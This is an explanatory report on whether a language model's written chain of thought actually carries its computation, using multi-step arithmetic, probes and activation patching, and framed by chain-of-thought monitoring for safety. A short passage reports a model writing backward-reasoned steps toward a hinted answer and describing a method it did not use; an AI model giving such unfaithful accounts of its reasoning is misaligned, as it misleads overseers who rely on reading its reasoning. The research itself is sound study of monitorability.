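# Does written reasoning carry the computation? Evidence from multi-step arithmetic

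## What it means for a written step to carry a computation

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. For example, a model asked for the total price of three books and a pen may first write the price of the three books, then add the price of the pen. Writing such steps often makes the answer more accurate. The steps also look like a record of how the model reached the answer, but they may not be one. The model may compute the total as it writes the steps, or it may have computed the total before writing anything, in which case the steps play no part in producing it.

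Whether a written step carries the computation matters for AI safety. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, propose automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. Such monitors are of little use if the text has no connection to what the model computes. Arithmetic is convenient for testing this connection because the experimenter knows every intermediate value in advance, and so can look for it inside the model, change it, and predict what the new answer should be if the step matters.

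### How a model writes

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a plus sign. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program then picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Researchers who study chains usually pick the most probable token.

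Nearly all current models share a design called the transformer, which is a stack of layers. Each token enters at the bottom of the stack as a list of numbers. Each layer rewrites that list, mixing in information from the lists of earlier tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the list at the top. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) studied small models including Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers and 1,536 numbers in each hidden state, so a problem of 20 tokens produces 560 hidden states.

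Inside this grid, information moves up through the layers and forward from earlier tokens to later ones, but never down. If the model computes at layer 20 that B is 5, higher layers at later tokens can use that result, but layers 1 to 20 at those tokens cannot. Once the model writes "5", the token enters at the bottom layer like any other input, and all 28 layers can work on it. Korbak and colleagues point out that the chain is the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones, and they describe it as a form of working memory.

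According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), the number of layers limits how many operations a transformer can carry out one after another when it answers at once, but with T written steps that number can rise to T. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes the usual proof, in which the transformer imitates a general-purpose computer by writing out the history of the machine's computation as tokens and working out each next step from them.

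These results show what a suitably built transformer could do, not that a trained model uses its chain this way on a particular problem. A 28-layer model may well be able to do a couple of one-digit additions without writing out the steps. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) gives more direct evidence about trained behaviour, though only from one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. On two synthetic tasks, the chain's tokens stored intermediate values much as variables do in a computer program.

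### One problem, two accounts

Take this problem and the chain a model might write for it:

> Problem: A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?
>
> Chain: B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6

The problem comes from *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), though the chain in that paper first restates A = 1 + B. The value 5 is a sub-answer, an intermediate value needed for the final answer. The order of the equations matters because the first one mentions B before B has a value, so the model can compute neither A nor B until it reaches the 3. It then has all the information it needs, and it can use the next few tokens, "; A = ?", to compute both before it starts to write.

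On one account, the model computes the answer while reading the problem. Some hidden state already contains 6 by the question mark, and the chain then spells out the steps towards it. On the other account, no hidden state over the problem contains 6. The model obtains 5 around the point where it writes "B = 5", takes that 5 from the chain when it writes "A = 1 + 5", and obtains 6 only at the end. The model could also compute 5 before the chain begins and 6 during it.

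All of these produce identical text, so researchers cannot tell them apart by reading the chain. They have to look inside the model or interfere with it.

The claim under test is that the model computes while it writes. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference), Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) report that models have not derived an answer when they finish reading the problem, and that they compute sub-answers and answers while generating the chain of thought. They conclude that the chain faithfully reflects the computation. The claim has changed since the 2024 version of the work, which took an in-between position in which models computed simple sub-answers, such as 5, before the chain began.

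### Need, dependence and description

The question "Does the reasoning matter?" can mean whether the model needs the chain to get the answer right, whether the answer depends on the chain once the model has written it, or whether the chain accurately describes the computation. Here, a step is load-bearing if changing it, or changing the hidden states at its tokens, changes what the model writes later or its final answer. A chain is faithful if it correctly reports how the model reached the answer. Some papers use "faithful" to mean what this report calls load-bearing.

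A model may not need its written steps even when its answer depends on them and they truly describe its computation. Similarly, a person who can do a sum in their head may still work it out on paper and take the total from the paper. Kudo and colleagues report that, on problems like the running example, Qwen2.5-7B gets nearly everything right with a chain and 77.8% right when it must answer at once. So it can solve most of these problems without written steps. But when it does write them, its answer depends on them, since replacing hidden states in the chain changes the answer. If the paper's conclusion is right, the chain is also a true description of the computation.

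Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, make this distinction explicit. Removing steps shows whether the model depends on its chain. Their method instead plants an error in one step and makes the model continue, which shows whether a wrong chain constrains what follows.

Dependence can occur without the other two. Liu found that small models tend to copy the last number in a chain, and that they follow a wrong one even on sums they could have finished from the earlier steps if it had been missing. The answer then depends on that number, even though the model did not need it and the correct steps above it do not describe where the answer came from.

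A model can need a written step and depend on it even if the text describes none of the computation. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that, with adequate training data, a row of dots written where a chain of thought would go made transformers more accurate on certain problems. These problems had parts that a model can work on in parallel. Each dot adds a column of hidden states, where the computation happens.

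A description can also be false. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports how a Claude model adds 36 and 59: one internal path estimates the rough size of the sum, another finds the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That explanation comes after the answer, so we wouldn't expect it to carry the computation. Another case is more troubling because the model wrote the steps before the answer. Given a hint about the answer to a hard problem, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted number. On an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, the researchers did find an internal representation of the step the model had written, the square root of 64.

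A written step can also describe a computation accurately without carrying any of it. Anthropic also traced how a model answered a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model represented Texas internally and went from there to Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the output became Sacramento. If a model did all that and then wrote "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin", the text would match the computation, but deleting it might change nothing.

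### Three arrows

A diagram of the problem, the chain and the answer makes the dependence question easier to handle. An arrow from one item to another means that changing the first, with the remaining item held fixed, changes the second. Arrows can go from problem to chain, from chain to answer, and from problem directly to answer. If the model computes while writing, the problem affects the answer mainly through the chain. If the answer is predetermined, the problem produces both the chain and the answer, and they agree only because they have a common source.

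Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, named four ways an answer can relate to the instruction and the written steps. In a causal chain, the answer depends only on the steps. In a common cause, it depends only on the instruction. In full connection it depends on both, and in isolation it depends on neither. To see which pattern held, they changed the steps while keeping the instruction fixed, then changed the instruction while keeping the steps fixed.

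Results for GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, varied by task. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, putting random digits in the chain cut accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%. On the addition of long numbers, the same change lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 76.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. More than 60% of the wrong chains for addition ended in a right answer. Multiplication showed both influences. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) later applied the same scheme to DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

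These patterns provide only limited evidence about whether the answer was predetermined. Bao and colleagues kept the question the same and changed the wording around it, for instance by adding a remark that the answer was probably some wrong number. Their instruction arrow therefore measures how easily the surrounding text sways the model, not whether the model computed 6 directly from the equations.

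*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) changes the problem itself. In the running example, this could mean changing B = 2 + 3 to B = 2 + 4, so that the correct chain contains B = 6 and the answer is 7. The method then places the new chain under the original problem. If the model answers 7, the chain has determined the answer (an indirect effect of the problem, through the chain). If it answers 6, the problem has affected the answer directly. Real models may do some of each, and the mixture can vary between problems. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) replaced the hidden states at the chain's tokens on GSM8K problems that the model had solved correctly. For some problems the answer relied heavily on those states, and for others the replacement had no specific effect.

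The main tests line up with the arrows as follows.

| Test | What the experimenter does | What it examines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No-chain accuracy | Makes the model answer at once | Whether the model can get from problem to answer without a chain |
| Linear probe | Trains a simple classifier to read a value, such as 5, from a hidden state | No arrow: only where the value is readable |
| Activation patching over the problem | Swaps in hidden states from a run on another problem and keeps the chain's text fixed | Problem to answer |
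| Activation patching over the chain | Makes the same swap at the chain's tokens | Chain to answer |
| Corrupted chain | Alters a written step, then lets the model continue or answer | Chain to answer |
| Patching over the problem, with free writing | Swaps the problem's hidden states and lets the model write a new chain | Problem to chain, mixed with the other two arrows |

Kudo and colleagues study the arrows from problem to answer and from chain to answer, and leave the arrow from problem to chain outside their scope. Jia and Mu make a claim only about the arrow from chain to answer.

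No row in the table tests description by itself, and showing that the chain affects the answer does not establish it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) measured how much of a prompt hint's effect on the answer passes through chains that never mention the hint. Such a chain can carry the hint's effect without describing the hint. The best available argument for description in arithmetic combines two kinds of evidence. Using linear probes, Kudo and colleagues conclude that the model computes the value 5 while it writes the chain, and their patching experiments show that changing the hidden states in the chain changes later steps.

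### Writing the chain and reading out the answer

"Chain to answer" still covers two stages. The model first writes the chain, and each step may feed into the next. In the second stage, the readout, it turns the finished chain into a final answer. Liu isolates the readout by giving the model a complete chain, sometimes an altered one, and having it produce only the answer. He makes no claim about what the model computes while it writes. A model could perform real computation at every step and then read out the result by a crude rule such as "take the last number".

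Where the chain stops determines how much the readout still has to compute. In Liu's format, the chain normally already contains the result, so the readout only has to copy it. If the chain in the running example stops after "A = 1 + 5", the model still has to do the addition. An experiment that changes the last number before the answer can therefore test copying in one format and arithmetic in another, even though both are described as testing the chain.

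Kudo and colleagues make a claim about how the model writes the chain as well as how it reads the answer from it. Their patching experiments test what determines the 5 in "B = 5", the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", and the final 6. When they call the chain faithful to the answer, they have mostly measured dependence, meaning that changing the chain's hidden states changes the answer. Their abstract also calls the chain a faithful reflection of the internal computation. This stronger claim requires that the 6 is not already present before the first written token, and that the model is not also computing the sum by a second route that the text leaves out.

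## Choosing the problems and checking that the written steps are needed

To look for a sub-answer inside a model, an experimenter needs to know the sub-answer's value and the earliest token at which the model could have computed it. Kudo and colleagues get both by generating their problems with a program. Each problem is a list of equations followed by a question about one variable. An equation can set a variable equal to a digit (B = 2), to the sum or difference of two digits (B = 2 + 3), or to a digit plus or minus another variable (A = 1 + B). The program picks the letters, digits and signs at random.

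### Five levels of problem

The problems come in five levels, and all problems in a level share one layout. The sixth token, for example, has the same role in every Level 3 problem, so the experimenter can compare hidden states across thousands of problems.

| Level | Example | Operations needed | Variables that wait for a later equation | Irrelevant equations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A = 1 + B, B = 2; A = ? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
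| 2 | A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A; B = ? | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ? | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ? | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ? | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The running example is a Level 3 problem. Level 2 requires the same two additions, but in an order that lets a model work out A = 5 from the first equation and then only have to add 1.

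Level 4 adds an equation that the question never uses. The model can learn to skip it from the three worked examples at the start of the prompt, which have the same layout and in which the third equation never matters either.

Every value in every problem is a single digit, so each sub-answer is one token in the Qwen models and a probe only has to choose among ten values. Kudo and colleagues train their probes on 10,000 problems and test them on 2,000 others, and no arithmetic expression appears in both sets. A probe that had only learned to associate the tokens of training expressions, such as "1 + 2", with their answers would therefore fail the test.

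This rule guards against memorisation by the probe but not by the language model, which will have seen 2 + 3 = 5 many times in training. The constraints also leave few problems. At Level 3, there are 110 ways to write the right-hand side of B's equation and 1,210 different problems in all, not counting the choice of letters.

### Longer sums, multiplication and word problems

A model is more likely to need its chain on harder problems, but these problems also make the experiment harder to control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared answers with and without a chain on 25 tasks. On multi-step arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B scored 89% with a chain and 2% when it had to answer directly. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66% and 0%. The chain is clearly needed on these problems. However, longer calculations tend to produce numbers with several digits,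 so a sub-answer can take up several tokens. More of the chains are also wrong, so the value the model wrote at a given token may not be the one the experimenter expects.

The schoolbook method for multi-digit multiplication produces many known intermediate values: the digit products, the carries and the partial results to add up. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on such problems. The model was nearly perfect when trained on written steps, but when trained only on questions and answers, it began to struggle at three-digit by three-digit problems and failed completely on larger ones. Even with written steps, the model did not always follow the schoolbook method written in its chain. When one of the numbers was 1, it often copied the other number and ignored the carries in the chain. An experimenter who altered one of those carries would see no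 effect and might wrongly conclude that the model used none of the chain.

Writing a chain also greatly improves accuracy on word problems, which are closer to how people use language models. In the 25-task comparison, Qwen2.5-7B scored 90% on GSM8K with a chain and 20% without, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 85% with a chain and 9% without. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found a similar gap for a Qwen 7B model, which scored 91.1% with a chain and 23.1% without. The same model scored 90.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, with or without a chain, so a chain does not help on every task.

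Word problems are difficult to use because they can often be solved in more than one way. Suppose someone buys four books at 6 dollars each and returns one. The solver can multiply 4 by 6 to get 24 and then subtract 6, or multiply 3 by 6. Only the first method has 24 as a sub-answer, so if a probe doesn't find 24 in the hidden states, the model may have used the second method.

As a compromise, Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, uses a program to fill in the numbers in fixed stories, such as one about a girl with stickers. Some stories come in two versions that differ in only one phrase. In one version a friend gives the girl more stickers, and in the other someone takes some away, so the sub-answer changes from a sum to a difference.

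Kudo's equations are the most tightly controlled of these designs, but they are also the easiest problems, and a model may not need written steps to solve them.

### Accuracy without a chain

Experimenters can check whether a model needs the written steps by measuring its no-chain accuracy, which means giving it only the question and requiring an immediate answer. They should do this before any test on the chain, because it affects how to interpret the results. Suppose an experimenter changes "B = 5" to "B = 7" in the chain and the model still answers 6. The model may have corrected the error. It may also have solved the problem from the question without using the chain, but only if it can solve that problem without written steps. The check is therefore most useful as a control on each individual problem, with the same model and wording as the main experiment.

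To get a model to answer at once, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, show it ten examples that contain only questions and answers, switch off its reasoning mode, and prefill its reply with "Answer:". Kudo and colleagues use examples in which "A = 6" directly follows the question. Even then, Shalev Merin counts five tokens between the end of B's equation and the answer digit: the semicolon, the letter in the question, the question mark, and the "A" and "=" of the answer line. The model can use the hidden states at all of them.

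With a full chain, Qwen2.5-7B solves every test problem at all five levels. Eight of the nine models that Kudo and colleagues tested score above 98% at every level. The ninth, Llama3.2-3B, is the smallest and drops to 38% at Level 5. Qwen2.5-7B still scores 99.5% with a shortened chain that gives only the results, "B = 5, A = 6".

Qwen2.5-7B had scored 77.8% on the two-step test without a chain. When Shalev Merin repeated the test, the model scored 69% on random problems of the same kind and 76% on a more restricted set built for other tests. Lucky guesses explain little of these scores. If the model picked one of the ten digits at random whenever it could not solve a problem, a score of 77.8% would mean it solved about 75% of the problems, and 69% would mean about 66%.

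Kudo and colleagues chose controlled arithmetic to avoid cases that do not require a chain of reasoning, and they say their tasks presumably require step-by-step reasoning. That premise is mostly false for this model on these two-step problems, so we cannot assume that the model needs the written steps and conclude from this that they carry the computation.

The problems look easy, but that does not refute the claim that the model computes while it writes, and in some ways it makes the claim more interesting. If the model could not solve the problems without a chain, we would expect to find no answer in its hidden states before the chain starts. If it can solve most of them and the answer is still absent, it is putting off work it could have done earlier. The no-chain run measures what the model can do when the worked examples call for an immediate digit, and the model may do something else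 when a chain is coming.

It would help to separate the problems the model solves without a chain from those it does not. If the model determines any answers before writing the chain, it probably does so in the first group. Kudo and colleagues report their main results for the two groups together.

A correct no-chain answer also doesn't show how the model got it. The problem A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 amounts to 1 + 2 + 3, and a model can reach 6 by adding 1 and 2 first, without representing B = 5. Shalev Merin points out that some of the evidence from no-chain runs is also consistent with the model having memorised a table indexed by the three digits. Memorisation is plausible because there are only 1,210 distinct problems.

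### More steps without writing them

Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, tested how well a model does multi-step arithmetic without writing out the steps. A typical problem is E = 8, D = E - 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5, A = B - 1, and the model must complete "A=" immediately. Yu counts the starting value as a step, so this five-step problem needs four operations. A three-step problem needs two, like Kudo's Levels 2 and 3. All values lie between 0 and 19.

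Qwen2.5-72B, a model about ten times as large as the one in Kudo's main experiments, got 99.8% of three-step problems, 83.2% of four-step problems and 65.2% of five-step problems right without writing its steps. When Yu reversed the order of the equations, so that each variable appears before the equation that gives its value, accuracy fell to 89.0%, 41.9% and 14.9%. Dividing all the numbers by ten instead lowered accuracy much less, to 59.1% on five-step problems. When Yu let the 1.5B, 7B and 72B Qwen2.5 models write their steps, all three scored close to 100% in every format.

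So the order of the equations matters a great deal when the model cannot write its steps, but hardly at all when it can. A natural explanation is that in the original order the model can update a running value as each equation arrives. In the reversed order, it can start only at the last equation and must then do everything at once. Yu instead suspects that the model may be guessing from experience rather than calculating step by step, because probes could hardly read the intermediate values at the last token of the prompt. Reversed equations are presumably rarer in training text, so this explanation would also predict a drop.

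Yu also reports that models of around 7 billion parameters could hardly solve multi-step problems without a chain, which seems to conflict with the 77.8% that Kudo and colleagues found. Yu's problems use larger numbers, and the sample prompt includes an instruction to answer directly but no worked examples. Either difference could explain the gap. A low no-chain score under one prompt therefore does not prove that the model needs the chain, because it might solve the problems without one under a better prompt.

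Of these problems, the reversed five-step ones come closest to what an experimenter would want. The experimenter knows every intermediate value, the values stay small, and even a 72B model fails about 85% of the time without a chain and almost never with one. Kudo's Level 5 problems also use reverse order, with three operations, but the published no-chain figure for Qwen2.5-7B is for the two-step problems.

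### What a limited number of layers rules out

Theory gives reasons to expect that written steps become indispensable once problems are long enough. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied two school tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations. They kept the numbers from growing by working modulo a prime, which means keeping only the remainder after division by that prime.

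Their negative result concerns transformers that answer at once. For any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on how the size of the hidden states grows with problem length, there is a length at which no such transformer evaluates every expression correctly. The proof compares two classes of problems. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class computed by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size. Evaluating expressions is at least as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class whose circuits may deepen in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. The theorem assumes that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, which most specialists believe but nobody has proved.

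A transformer with only five layers and hidden states of fixed size can write a correct chain of steps for expressions of any length. On each line, the model carries out one operation and copies the rest of the expression, then continues from the new line. Feng and colleagues also trained transformers on these and two other tasks. Models that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those that wrote their steps learned the tasks and did well on longer inputs than they had trained on.

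Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the number of written steps affects which problems a transformer can solve. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer gains very little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can imitate any finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one by one and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Such a machine can track the last digit of a running total. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The last two results assume small changes to the standard transformer design.

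These theorems have very little bearing on A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3. They show that a transformer must fail at some expression length but don't specify that length, and Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers in which to do two additions. By their definition, a model also fails if it gets a single expression wrong, whereas an experimenter cares about average accuracy.

The proof also does not rule out an immediate answer to Kudo's and Yu's problems, however long they get. The hard expressions in the proof mix addition and multiplication inside brackets, while these problems use only addition and subtraction in a fixed order. Each problem therefore unfolds into a single sum with plus and minus signs, and circuits of constant depth can add up a list of numbers of any length. However, Yu's falling scores suggest that Qwen2.5-72B has not found a reliable way to do this.

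The same caution applies to benchmark results. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* treats GSM8K as a set of problems that a fixed number of layers cannot solve, and reports that chain-of-thought raised accuracy by an average of 60.6 percentage points across three models. But GSM8K is a finite set of short problems, while the theorems concern problems that grow without limit. We would expect this gain if depth were the bottleneck, but it would also appear if the models had never learned to solve such problems without written steps.

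Two recent papers try to measure the depth available to real models. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without passing through an interpretable step such as written text, and calculates upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related measure and finds that, across open-weight models, it closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Both measures depend on the model's design and don't show how much of its depth a trained model uses on a sum, so it is still necessary to measure no-chain accuracy.

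### Training the written steps away

A model that needs written steps can sometimes learn to do without them. Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber (2024) fine-tuned models on multi-digit multiplication and GSM8K problems with full chains, then gradually removed the steps until the models answered directly after the question. According to Baherwani and colleagues, models trained this way scored over 50% on GSM8K with no visible reasoning, compared with 9% to 23% for the ordinary 7B and 8B models without a chain.

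Yu tested a 7B Mistral model that had gone through this training on GSM8K. It solved 78.2% of the three-step problems, 31.9% of the four-step problems and 4.8% of the five-step problems. In this model, unlike in Qwen2.5-72B, probes could follow the sub-answers as they appeared in successively higher layers. On five-step problems, the model ran out of layers before finishing. In practice, this 32-layer model reached the layer limit after about three operations.

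The skill was also brittle. Reversing the equations cut accuracy on three-step problems from 78.2% to 13.7%, and dividing the numbers by ten cut it to 10.0%. The training seems to have taught the model to work internally on problems in a familiar format. So two models with the same architecture can differ in whether they need the written steps, and a small change of format can make a model need them again.

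### Filler tokens

Another way to remove meaningful steps is to replace them with filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem, such as the rows of dots in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. In 3SUM, one of that paper's tasks, the model sees a list of numbers and must decide whether it contains three whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every column. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because the first digits of the last three add up to 10, and so do the second digits.

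A small four-layer transformer solved 3SUM perfectly when a row of dots separated the list from the answer. Without the dots it failed, even after five times as much training. The researchers' intended method adds one pair of numbers at each dot. The next layer checks whether a third number completes the pair, and the answer token attends to all the dots to find a success. The computation at each dot doesn't depend on the result at any other dot.

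A dot, unlike a written 5, does not bring a result from a high layer back to the bottom, which limits the method. In theory, a transformer with dots stays within TC⁰, so dots cannot replace the chain on long problems where each step truly depends on the one before. The small models also learned to use dots only when their training included chains that spelled out the pairwise sums in this parallel form. Chains that adapted to each problem, which are closer to how people write out their reasoning, did not teach them to use dots. In earlier tests, the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler.

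Newer models gain some accuracy from filler tokens without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on a task called two-fact addition from 21.1% to 24.1%, and that 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question did not help, as one would expect if the models use the extra tokens to work on the question.

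### No-chain arithmetic in frontier models

Baherwani and colleagues provide the broadest recent measurements. They tested thirteen models on multiplying two four-digit numbers and on arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations. The nested problems follow tests published in 2025 by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The models had to answer without written steps, either immediately or after filler text that counts from 1 to 100. Accuracy for nine of the models is shown below, in per cent.

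| Model | Nested arithmetic, direct | Nested arithmetic, after filler | Multiplication, direct | Multiplication, after filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 92.0 | 95.1 |
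| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | 16.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

For the models with an asterisk, the researchers could not write the start of the reply themselves, and they warn that this may have skewed which answers entered the results. The 30-point gain for Claude Opus 4.6 deserves caution because the paper's abstract reports improvements of up to 13 points. The researchers also did not control how each provider ran its model. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% on multiplication through an outside provider but 90.6% when they ran it locally. They present the numbers as evidence of how filler affects each model, not as a ranking of the models.

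Even so, the differences between models are large. Without a chain, Qwen3-235B fails nearly all problems with five to seven operations, while GPT-5.5 solves almost all of them. If that score holds up, GPT-5.5 does not need the chains it writes for such problems. Similarly, the fine-tuned 1.5B model could not do large multiplications without written steps, but several of these models do four-digit multiplication almost perfectly without them.

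Qwen3.5-397B is nearly perfect on multiplication but solves fewer than one in five of the nested problems. One possible reason is that a model can compute all the digit products of a multiplication in parallel, while the outer operations in a nested expression depend on the results of the inner ones. If so, nested or reversed problems are a better choice than multiplication for making the written steps necessary.

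The gains from filler are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5 improved by about 10 points on both tasks when given an unrelated list of numbers, which suggests that it computes something useful over those tokens. But in one experiment with Qwen3-235B on multiplication, filler still helped when the researchers blocked it from receiving any information from earlier tokens, so its hidden states could not have contained any computation about the question. The filler may have helped by changing the positions of later tokens or how the model distributed its attention.

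Experimenters studying written reasoning therefore have to repeat the no-chain check for every new model, both with and without filler. Claude Opus 4.5 fails more than half of the nested problems when it answers directly but only 43% after counting to 100, so its direct score understates what it can do without a meaningful chain.

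## Testing which internal states the answer depends on

A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a value from a hidden state, shows where that value is readable, but the model may not use the value there. Shalev Merin shows this with questions like the Dallas example, which ask Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country that contains a given city. The model never writes the country's name, but from layer 12 upwards, a linear probe can read the country from the hidden state at the last token of the question in at least 92% of cases. Shalev Merin replaced the whole hidden state at that token with the one from a question about a city in another country. At layers up to 20, this hardly ever changed the answer. The same replacement at the last token of the city's name, in layers 4 to 12, changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82% to 84% of cases.

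Replacing hidden states in this way is called activation patching. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the usual version, in which the model gives the right answer in one run and fails in another run on an altered input. The researcher copies a hidden state from the successful run into the failing one. If the model then gives the right answer, that state carried information needed for the answer. Kudo and colleagues instead use two problems that the model can solve, and check whether copying states from the first problem into the second makes the model give the first problem's answer.

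### Two problems and one transplant

Their worked example transfers hidden states from the first problem to the second. Each chain has six steps, three of which copy equations from the problem. The table shows the other three.

| | Problem | Steps that add something new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Donor | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4; A = ? | B = 6, A = 1 + 6, A = 7 |
| Recipient | A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3; A = ? | B = 4, A = 2 + 4, A = 6 |

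The experimenter runs the model on the donor problem and its chain and records every hidden state. The model then runs on the recipient problem, but a program supplies the recipient's chain token by token, up to the final "A =", so the model cannot write a different one. During this run, the program also replaces a chosen block of hidden states with the donor's states from the same token positions and layers. The model then predicts a single token. If it writes 6, the patch has not changed the answer, and if it writes 7, the answer depended on something in that block.

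Each block covers one equation and four layers. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and the question and the steps of the chain contain nine equations in total, so there are 63 blocks to test. The three target tokens are the final answer and, in the notation of the running example, the 5 in "B = 5" and the 5 in "A = 1 + 5". For the last two, the program supplies the text only up to the target.

The success rate is the percentage of the 2,000 test cases in which the patched model writes the donor's token. The unchanged rate is the percentage in which it still writes the recipient's token. A high unchanged rate means that the patch had little effect. (The paper's appendix has this the wrong way round.)

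### The latest equation matters most

In Qwen2.5-7B, patching the chain often changed the final answer to the donor's, while patching the problem had a limited effect. The intermediate targets followed the same pattern. The 5 in "B = 5" depended on the equation just before it in the chain, "B = 2 + 3". Patching the same equation in the problem statement had almost no effect, although Kudo and colleagues could partly decode B from the hidden states there with a linear probe.

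Kudo and colleagues call this a recency bias. A patch succeeded only if it covered the equation that contains the target token, the latest equation with the information needed to compute it, or the latest equation that states the value directly.

Some of this is true by construction. The model picks each token from the final-layer hidden state at the previous token, so replacing that state with the donor's produces the donor's digit whatever came earlier. The patches over earlier equations are more informative.

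One of these patches tests whether the model reuses its written sub-answer. When the model writes the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", it could look up the 5 it already wrote or add 2 and 3 again. If it added them again, patching the chain's "B = 2 + 3" should have an effect. Kudo and colleagues found a strong effect only from the equation right before, "B = 5". They conclude that the model probably relies on the stored result. The experiment supports this when the written result agrees with its equation, but it doesn't show what the model does when they disagree.

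Shalev Merin found a similar dependence on the written digit with a narrower intervention. Only some directions in a hidden state vary with the value of B. Shalev Merin estimated those directions from average states for each value, then replaced only that part of the state. In the short chain format "B = 5, A = 6", replacing that part at the written 5 changed the answer four tokens later, as predicted, in 81% of pairs, compared with 89% for replacing the whole state.

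The separation between problem and chain is weaker outside the main Qwen models. In the Llama, Yi and Mistral models, and in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 5 in "B = 5" also depended weakly on states in the problem statement. These models might have computed B early, or they might have read the digits 2 and 3 from the problem as well as from the chain. Patching a whole equation cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it replaces the digits and any computed value together. Kudo and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that hidden states mix several kinds of information, which may add noise to their results.

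### What the success rate can miss

The donor and the recipient differ in every number, so a patch can change the recipient's answer without producing the donor's, and the success rate misses such changes. Suppose a patch over the problem transfers only the donor's sub-answer, B = 6. The recipient still has its own equation, A = 2 + B, so the model would compute 2 + 6 = 8. Neither problem has 8 as its answer, so the success rate counts this as a failure, even though we would expect 8 if the model used a stored value of B.

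| What the patch transfers | Resulting computation | Output | Success rate counts it | Unchanged rate counts it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing that the model uses | 2 + 4 | 6 | No | Yes |
| The donor's finished answer | None | 7 | Yes | No |
| Only the donor's sub-answer, B = 6 | 2 + 6 | 8 | No | No |
| Only the 1 in the donor's equation for A | 1 + 4 | 5 | No | No |
| Only the 4 in the donor's equation for B | 2 + (1 + 4) | 7 | Yes | No |

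The last row shows the opposite error. Here the patch moves a single digit, and the output happens to equal the donor's answer.

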